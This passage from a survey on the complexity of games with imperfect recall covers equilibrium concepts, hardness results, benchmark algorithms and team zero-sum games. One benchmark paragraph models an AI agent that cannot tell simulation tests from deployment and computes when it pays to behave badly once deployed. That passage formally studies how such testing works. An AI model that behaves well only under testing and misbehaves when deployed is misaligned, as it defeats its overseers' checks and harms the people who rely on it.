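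For any fixed y, p is a convex function of x, so the best x is always 0 or 1. It is 1 if y is below ½ and 0 if y is above ½. The only EDT equilibria are therefore (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the two ways to cut the edge. There are nine CDT equilibria, including (½, ½), where p = ½, the lowest value any strategy gives.

In a larger graph, the first sum pushes every probability in an approximate EDT equilibrium close to 0 or 1, and rounding them gives a locally maximal cut. Because edge weights are whole numbers, any vertex move that improves the cut improves it by at least 1, so a small enough error cannot outweigh the improvement. The permitted error has to shrink as the weights grow, and a weight can be exponentially larger than the number of digits needed to write it down, so the hardness result requires inverse-exponential precision. The result holds even with two actions per information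 set and absentmindedness of degree 2.

### CDT equilibria: following the slope

Since CDT equilibria are the KKT points of the ex ante utility function, one can look for them with projected gradient ascent. Each step adds to every action's probability a small multiple η of the utility's partial derivative with respect to that probability, then moves to the nearest valid strategy. For the absent-minded driver, one step changes the probability of continuing from c to c + η(2 − 3c). If c starts at 1 and η = 0.1, c becomes 0.9, then 0.83, then 0.781, and each step removes 30% of the remaining distance to the equilibrium at 2/3.

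In general, the number of steps grows polynomially with the size of the game and with 1/ε, so the problem is in P at inverse-polynomial precision, with no limit on the number of actions. At inverse-exponential precision, the method may need exponentially many steps, and researchers do not expect to find a fast alternative because the problem is CLS-complete. If CLS is smaller than PLS, as they also believe, CDT equilibria are still strictly easier to find than EDT equilibria at this precision.

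Tewolde and colleagues first proved CLS-completeness in 2023 for gains measured de se, and that proof needed the lower bound on visit frequencies. With the ex ante measure, all the quantities are polynomials whose rate of change has a manageable bound, so the proof works for every game.

CDT equilibria are also easier to check, since only deviations to pure actions need to be considered. Checking an EDT equilibrium requires maximising a polynomial over all distributions over actions, and nobody knows a simple general test for this. However, finding the best equilibrium of either kind is as hard as finding an optimal strategy, because the best equilibrium is itself optimal.

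### Forgetting in place of a coin

Many of the hard games above start with a chance move, so one might suspect that chance causes the difficulty. But an absentminded player can produce the same randomness herself. Suppose she visits an information set twice and chooses left or right each time. If she makes the same choice twice, she gets nothing. "Left, right" leads to one continuation of the game, with an expected payoff of A, and "right, left" leads to another, with an expected payoff of B. If she goes left with probability p, her utility is

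p(1 − p) · (A + B).

As long as A + B is positive, the player does best with p = ½, whatever she plans to do later. She then reaches each continuation with probability ¼, so her expected payoff is ¼(A + B). This is half of the ½(A + B) she would get if a fair coin chose the continuation, so she ranks strategies for the rest of the game the same way in both cases.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* replaces a chance move that has 2ᵗ equally likely outcomes with t such pairs of choices. With two or more pairs, always going left would be a CDT equilibrium. The player would get nothing, but changing a single choice would not help her because the other pairs would still match. The construction rules out this equilibrium with a penalty of 1 if the first two choices match.

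All the hardness results carry over to games without chance moves. Removing the chance moves adds one information set, and the degree of absentmindedness grows only logarithmically with the size of the tree. Some absentmindedness is unavoidable, because a single player who faces neither chance nor absentmindedness can pick the leaf with the highest payoff and take the actions that lead to it.

### When forgetting does little harm

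Some kinds of forgetting do not make optimal play hard to compute. A player has A-loss recall if she only loses information by forgetting which action she took at some earlier information set. More precisely, for any two nodes she cannot tell apart, her histories are either the same or the same up to some information set where she took different actions. The player who chooses left or right twice, with no memory of the first choice, has A-loss recall, but a player who sees a card and later forgets it does not.

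A one-player game with A-loss recall can be solved in polynomial time. According to *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016), one can split the information sets just enough to restore perfect recall and solve the resulting game. The solution also works for the forgetful player. If she follows a pure plan, she can infer her earlier actions from it, so she loses nothing by forgetting them. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) contrasts this with imperfect recall in general, where even a best response to fixed opponents is NP-hard to compute.

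*Simplifying imperfect recall games* extends the class of easy games by changing the order of moves. In one example, Alice and Bob form a team and each choose a side of a coin after someone rolls a die. They win if the sides match after an even roll or differ after an odd one. The faces of the die are numbered from 0, and Alice learns only which pair contains the roll (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on). Bob then chooses without seeing the roll or Alice's choice. If we treat the team as one player, the combined player forgets what Alice knew about the die, so it does not have A-loss recall. If Bob chooses first, the combined player forgets only his choice, which A-loss recall allows. Changing the order does not affect expected utility, because each leaf's probability is a product of the same factors. An algorithm can find such a reordering, or determine that none exists, in time proportional to the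 size of the tree.

Reordering does not always work. Every game without absentmindedness has an equivalent game with A-loss recall, but the new game may be much larger. The paper constructs games of size about n² whose smallest equivalent with A-loss recall has size at least about 2ⁿ. Some such growth is expected, because otherwise the conversion would give a fast method for an NP-hard problem.

With A-loss recall, then, a single player would gain nothing from a better memory. In other games she may gain a lot. If she sees one of n cards and must later name it from memory for a payoff of 1, forgetting reduces her expected payoff from 1 to 1/n. The loss can also be large in games without chance moves, such as that of the absent-minded driver. In their work on the value of recall, Berker and colleagues bound the possible gain in terms of the structure of the chance moves and the degree of absentmindedness.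 Calculating the gain exactly is hard in general, since it requires finding the optimal payoff under imperfect recall.

### Algorithms on benchmark games

Worst-case results don't show how well algorithms do on typical games. In 2026 Tewolde and colleagues published the first benchmark collection for one-player games with imperfect recall and ran eight algorithms on 61 of these games. Some of the games have more than ten million nodes.

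The collection contains three types of game. In the first, a tester simulates an AI agent several times and deploys it only if it behaves well each time. The agent cannot tell simulation from deployment. Suppose it gets 10 for bad behaviour once deployed, 1 for good behaviour, and 0 if it fails a test. Before deployment, the tester runs a simulation with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second one with the same probability. If the agent behaves well with probability g, its utility is

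(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

The optimum is at g ≈ 0.55 and yields about 2.43. Always behaving badly yields 2 and is a CDT equilibrium, because an agent that would probably fail the next test gains little by passing one test more often.

The second type resembles the game Battleship. The agent searches a network for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and must forget each unsuitable person it checks, for privacy reasons. The third type consists of random trees.

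The commercial solver Gurobi looks for a global optimum, while the other algorithms look for CDT equilibria. These include projected gradient ascent, a variant called AMSGrad that adapts its step sizes, and several versions of regret matching, a method previously used mostly for two-player zero-sum games such as poker. Regret matching keeps a running score for each action, which goes up when the action's partial derivative is above the average for the current strategy and down when it is below. The player then chooses actions in proportion to their positive scores. The version called RM+ also resets negative scores to zero. If the absent-minded driver uses RM+, he doesn't have to choose a step size. Starting at c = ½, he goes to 1, then 0.2, then 0.66, which is already close to 2/3.

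| Algorithm | Games in which it converged | Average rank for convergence (1 is best) | Games in which it matched the best payoff found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 8.00 | 36% |
| Gradient ascent | 72% | 5.08 | 44% |
| AMSGrad | 98% | 3.35 | 61% |
| Regret matching | 84% | 2.80 | 70% |
| RM+ | 90% | 2.70 | 70% |

Gurobi failed to finish on simulation games with more than about 100,000 nodes, and on other games with more than about 20,000. The paper's main conclusion is that regret matching beats gradient ascent, often by orders of magnitude. Its lead over AMSGrad is less clear. AMSGrad converged most often, although Tewolde and colleagues gave it an advantage by trying 27 settings for each game and reporting only the best. It was sometimes faster but ended at a worse equilibrium. In a search game with 2.2 million nodes, it took 23 minutes to reach a payoff of 15.87, while regret matching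 took 2 hours and 22 minutes to reach 16.36.

At the time of these experiments, regret matching had no known convergence guarantee for such problems. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) has since proved one for a version of RM+ and shown that plain regret matching can take exponentially long.

A CDT equilibrium can be far from optimal. Tewolde and colleagues constructed a game in which gradient ascent and regret matching both converge to an equilibrium that is arbitrarily worse than the optimum. In the games for which they list detailed results, however, the methods other than Gurobi reached the optimum whenever Gurobi finished and confirmed what it was, though those games were small. In a random game with 24,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time but had already found a strategy worth 0.72, while the other methods' typical results were between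 0.66 and 0.68.

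## Existence and hardness with several players

A single player with imperfect recall always has an optimal strategy, even if she cannot compute it, but when she faces an opponent, the game may have no Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved that every finite game with perfect recall has one, and in 2008 Philipp Wichardt published an example of a game with imperfect recall that has none.

### A penalty kick with a forgotten plan

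*Imperfect-Recall Games* presents a variant of Wichardt's game as a penalty shoot-out. The shooter picks left or right before the whistle and picks again just before she kicks, having forgotten her first choice. She scores only if her two choices match and the goalkeeper, who doesn't know them, jumps to the other side. She gets 3 for a goal and −1 otherwise, and the goalkeeper gets the negative of her payoff.

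Suppose the keeper jumps left with probability t. Going left twice scores with probability 1 − t and going right twice with probability t, while randomising at either decision risks a mismatch. If t is above ½, her only best reply is to go right twice. But then the keeper should always jump right, which would make t equal to 0. The same argument with the sides swapped rules out any t below ½. If t is ½, both sides are equally good for her, but she must still pick one to avoid mismatches, and then the keeper should always jump to that side, so no value of t gives a Nash equilibrium.

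If everyone randomises 50/50, the shooter's two choices match half the time and half of the matching shots go in, so she scores with probability ¼ and expects ¼ · 3 − ¾ · 1 = 0. If she always went left, she would score half the time and expect 1. The 50/50 profile is still an EDT equilibrium, because she gains nothing by changing one of her two decisions while the other stays random.

### What each side can guarantee

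In a two-player zero-sum game, the max-min value is the most the first player can guarantee herself if her opponent knows her strategy when he chooses his. The min-max value is the lowest payoff he can hold her to if she knows his strategy. The shooter's max-min value is 0, which she gets by randomising 50/50 at both decisions. She can't guarantee more, because the probabilities of two lefts and of two rights cannot both be above ¼, and a keeper who knows her strategy covers the more likely side. The min-max value is 1, since a keeper who jumps at random lets in half her shots if she sticks to one side.

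The difference between the two values is the duality gap, which is 1 here. With perfect recall the gap is always zero, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem. That theorem requires that players can average their plans. The shooter would like to average "left twice" and "right twice", but she draws independently each time, so she sometimes chooses left once and right once.

A zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium exactly when its gap is zero. *Imperfect-Recall Games* also gives an approximate version. If the gap is at most ε and both players use the strategies that give them their best guarantees, the payoff lies between the two values, so neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. Conversely, suppose an ε-equilibrium gives the first player a payoff of u. She cannot get more than u + ε against her opponent's strategy, so the min-max value is at most u + ε. He cannot push her payoff below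 u − ε against her strategy, so the max-min value is at least u − ε, and the gap is at most 2ε. The shoot-out has a gap of 1, so it has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below ½.

The shooter forgets only her own action, so she has A-loss recall, the mild kind of forgetting that leaves one-player games easy to solve. A-loss recall does not guarantee that a Nash equilibrium exists when there is an opponent. Čermák and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for one to exist in two-player games with A-loss recall, and show that computational problems related to existence are NP-hard even in these games.

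### Deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists

The shoot-out can be used to build larger games. Suppose the second player moves first and can either exit, which gives both players 0, or continue. If he continues, a fair coin toss determines whether they play the shoot-out, with him as goalkeeper, or another zero-sum game H, in which it is hard to tell how much the first player can guarantee.

If she can guarantee at least 0 in H, the whole game has an equilibrium in which she plans to play her safest strategy in both parts and he exits. Continuing would not help him, because she would then get at least 0 on average. She cannot gain by changing her plans either, because the players never reach those parts.

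If she cannot guarantee 0 in H, he can respond to any strategy of hers with one that makes her payoff there negative. He can also hold her to 0 or less in the shoot-out, so he prefers to continue. But then the players reach the shoot-out with positive probability and would have to be in equilibrium there, which is impossible. Deciding whether the whole game has a Nash equilibrium is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether she can guarantee 0 in H.

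If H is a hard one-player game, this makes the exact question ∃ℝ-hard, even for zero-sum games in which one player has perfect recall and the other has absentmindedness of degree 4. The question is in ∃∀ℝ because the answer is yes exactly when there is a profile such that no player gains from any alternative strategy. Its exact position between these classes is unknown. A related question, whether a player can guarantee a given payoff against an opponent, is also in ∃∀ℝ. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* shows that this question is both ∃ℝ-hard and ∀ℝ-hard, where ∀ℝ is the class of questions about whether a condition holds for all real numbers.

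The approximate version of the problem, distinguishing games that have an exact Nash equilibrium from games that do not even have an ε-equilibrium, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The hardness proof uses zero-sum games from Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2023), who showed that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to tell whether the first player in these games can guarantee a payoff of 0 or at most −ε. The games involve no absentmindedness and need only inverse-polynomial precision, so the existence problem is hard under the same restrictions. In one-player games, the corresponding question about optimal play is only NP-complete.

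### Tossing the coin before the match

One way to restore equilibria is to allow mixed strategies. If the shooter tosses a coin before the match and then goes left twice or right twice, her choices always match. She scores half the time whatever the keeper does, so she can guarantee 1 and the gap disappears. In general, a zero-sum game with mixed strategies is an ordinary matrix game whose rows and columns are the players' pure plans, so the minimax theorem applies. The drawback, as described earlier, is that the shooter must still know the result of the toss when she kicks.

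For a team, this means the members agree on a random joint plan before the game, even if they cannot communicate during it. It also makes the computation somewhat easier. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* proves that, in zero-sum games without absentmindedness where both players forget, computing a max-min strategy is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for behavioural strategies but Δ₂ᵖ-complete for mixed ones. Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems that an algorithm could solve in polynomial time if it could get the answer to any NP problem in a single step.

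The number of pure plans is usually exponential, so writing out the matrix is impractical. The same paper converts the game into an equivalent one with perfect recall, so that standard methods for games like poker apply. The converted game can be exponentially larger than the original, but a compressed form needs space of order N(b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹, where N is the number of nodes in the original, b is the branching factor and k measures how much information a player can forget. In experiments, this method was much faster than earlier ones when k was small.

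### When EDT equilibria fail to exist

In the original shoot-out, the shooter can tell her two decisions apart. Suppose now that she cannot, so that both belong to one information set and she must use the same probability s of going left each time. If we rescale the payoffs so that a goal is worth 1 and a failure 0, her utility is

s²(1 − t) + (1 − s)²t = (s − t)² + t(1 − t).

At s = t = ½ she scores with probability ¼. Changing only one choice does not help, because the other still matches it only half the time, so this is a CDT equilibrium. An EDT deviation changes both choices together, and always going left or always going right raises her probability of scoring to ½.

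The right-hand side of the formula shows why no EDT equilibrium exists. Whatever the keeper does, the shooter wants s to be as far from t as possible, so she picks s = 0 or s = 1. The keeper then wants t to equal s, but once it does, the shooter wants to switch sides. The game has two more CDT equilibria, in which the shooter always shoots to one side and the keeper always jumps to that side. The shooter never scores in these equilibria, but changing just one of her choices would only produce a mismatch.

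*Imperfect-Recall Games* studies a version with the original payoffs, except that the shooter gets λ if she goes left twice and the keeper also jumps left. It has an EDT equilibrium if and only if λ is at least 3. When λ ≥ 3, jumping left is never better for the keeper than jumping right, so he can always jump right while she always shoots left. When λ < 3, the players' best responses cycle between left and right, as before. Any equilibrium in which both randomise would have to satisfy the shooter's first-order condition, but her utility is then a convex function of s, so the choice that satisfies the condition minimises her utility.

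This threshold gives another hardness proof. If we replace the λ payoff with a one-player game for the shooter, an EDT equilibrium exists exactly when she can get at least 3 in that game. Deciding whether a game has an EDT equilibrium is therefore ∃ℝ-hard, and it is in ∃∀ℝ, as for Nash equilibria.

The approximate version is again Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even for zero-sum games with one information set per player, absentmindedness of degree 4 and inverse-polynomial precision. The proof starts from a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem about logical formulas with two groups of variables, x and y. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ and not-y₂ and y₃", and it is true if at least one clause is true. The problem is to decide whether some choice of x makes the formula true for every y.

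In the corresponding game, the first player has one action for each of her m variables, plus a spare action. She makes a variable true by playing its action with probability 1/m and false by playing it with probability 0, and the spare action gets the remaining probability. A heavy penalty keeps her close to these values. The second player sets the y variables in the same way but also has an action for opting out. Apart from penalties, the first player's utility is the number of true clauses minus ½, multiplied by the probability that the second player does not opt out.

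If some choice of x makes the formula true for every y, she can play it while he opts out, and neither can gain by deviating. Otherwise, he can always find a y that makes every clause false, so he prefers to stay in. To prevent an equilibrium in this case, the construction adds two clauses that together reward her when her last variable differs from his. Whenever every clause is false, she can therefore flip her last variable to make one true, and he can respond by choosing a new y. One of them can always gain by deviating, as with the shooter and the keeper.

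A general but slow algorithm works for both kinds of equilibrium. It first uses a solver for ∃∀ℝ questions to check whether an equilibrium exists. If so, it repeatedly halves the range of each action probability, keeping a half that still contains an equilibrium, until every remaining profile is an ε-equilibrium. The running time contains the factor (mN)^(m²), where m now stands for the total number of actions at all information sets. This is polynomial if m is fixed, even when absentmindedness makes the tree very large.

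### Why CDT equilibria always exist

Lambert, Marple and Shoham proved that CDT equilibria always exist by connecting games with imperfect recall to perfect-recall games with certain symmetries. A player who passes the same information set twice resembles two identical agents who must use the same probabilities, and a CDT deviation resembles a deviation by only one of them. Nash had already shown that symmetric games have symmetric equilibria. But the conversion can make the game grow factorially, so it does not efficiently reduce finding a CDT equilibrium to a standard problem.

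*Imperfect-Recall Games* avoids the conversion by applying a fixed-point argument directly to the forgetful game. Let g(a) be the advantage of action a, meaning what the player would gain ex ante by switching to it on one visit. At every information set, a map replaces the current probability μ(a) with

(μ(a) + max{0, g(a)}) / (1 + Σ max{0, g(b)}), summed over all actions b at that set.

Actions with a positive advantage receive extra weight, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. For example, if the absent-minded driver continues with probability ½, continuing has an advantage of ½ and exiting has an advantage of −½. His new probability of continuing is (½ + ½)/(1 + ½) = 2/3, which happens to be the equilibrium.

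The map is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some profile unchanged. Suppose an action had a positive advantage in that profile. The denominator would then be greater than 1, so any action without a positive advantage would lose probability unless its probability was already 0. Since the profile is unchanged, every action played with positive probability would need a positive advantage, which is impossible because the advantages, weighted by the current probabilities, average to zero. So no action has a positive advantage, and the profile is a CDT equilibrium.

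Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the map has a fixed point, but applying the map repeatedly may not reach it. Finding an approximate CDT equilibrium belongs to PPAD because the map is easy to compute and does not change too abruptly, and its approximate fixed points are approximate equilibria. The problem is also PPAD-hard, since it includes ordinary two-player games in which nobody forgets and the CDT equilibria are the Nash equilibria. It remains PPAD-hard even at inverse-polynomial precision, whereas gradient ascent solves the one-player problem efficiently at that precision.

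In terms of complexity class, finding a CDT equilibrium is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with perfect recall, and the same fixed-point and path-following methods apply. Even deciding whether an EDT equilibrium exists, however, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

The same two classes arise in symmetric games. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding a Nash equilibrium that preserves a game's symmetries is PPAD-complete in general and CLS-complete when all players share the same payoffs.

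### Zero-sum games and opposing teams

The PPAD-hardness proof for CDT equilibria uses games that are not zero-sum. Two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall are much easier, because linear programming finds a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time. Recent work on teams shows that zero-sum games lose this advantage when both sides have imperfect recall.

If two teammates replace the shooter in the shoot-out and must independently choose the same side, the 50/50 profile is a Nash equilibrium of the resulting three-player game, because neither teammate gains by deviating alone. With a single shooter, the profile is an EDT and CDT equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because she can gain by changing both choices. In general, a team whose members choose simultaneously corresponds to one forgetful player with a separate information set for each member, and the Nash equilibria among the members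 are that player's CDT equilibria.

| Teams with opposite interests | Finding a Nash equilibrium among the members | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One player against one | in P | exact |
| Several against one | CLS-complete | inverse-exponential |
| Several against several | PPAD-complete | inverse-polynomial |

In *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) prove that finding an equilibrium is hard when a team plays against one opponent, even if the team has only two members. They start from a game in which two players with the same payoffs must find a symmetric equilibrium, and add an opponent who forces the two to play alike. At inverse-polynomial precision, however, an efficient algorithm exists for this kind of team game.

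A second opponent changes this. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players against two, even at inverse-polynomial precision. For games with imperfect recall, this means that finding a CDT equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in zero-sum games with two forgetful players and no absentmindedness. Finding an EDT equilibrium is equally hard in these games because the two concepts coincide.

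This result builds on progress in min-max optimisation, where one player tries to minimise a function and the other to maximise it. A CDT equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is a point that satisfies both players' first-order conditions. In 2021 Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that finding such points is PPAD-hard when one player's choice restricts which choices the other can make. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) extended the hardness result to problems where neither player's choice restricts the other's, as in these games.

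Hardness proofs for equilibria usually make one player imitate the other, which is difficult when the players have opposite interests because the one being imitated wants to move away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore built two PPAD-hard problems into the same function. The solution solves one of these problems if the players' choices stay far enough apart where they should, and the other if they come too close. Their result also helps to explain why gradient methods often cycle in such problems. A single player's utility rises as she follows its slope, which gives a measure of progress, but two opponents keep undoing each other's gains.

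Anagnostides and colleagues (2025) show that, in games that look the same to both players, finding an equilibrium in which both play the same strategy is PPAD-complete. If both players start with the same strategy and follow the same learning rule, their strategies always match. So unless P = PPAD, no such rule can reach an equilibrium in polynomial time in every game of this kind.

These results all depend on unproved assumptions about complexity classes. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) gives a lower bound without such assumptions. It shows that algorithms that can only query the function's value and slope at chosen points need a number of queries exponential in 1/ε or in the number of variables. The bound is for smooth functions in general, so it does not rule out a faster method that reads the whole game tree.
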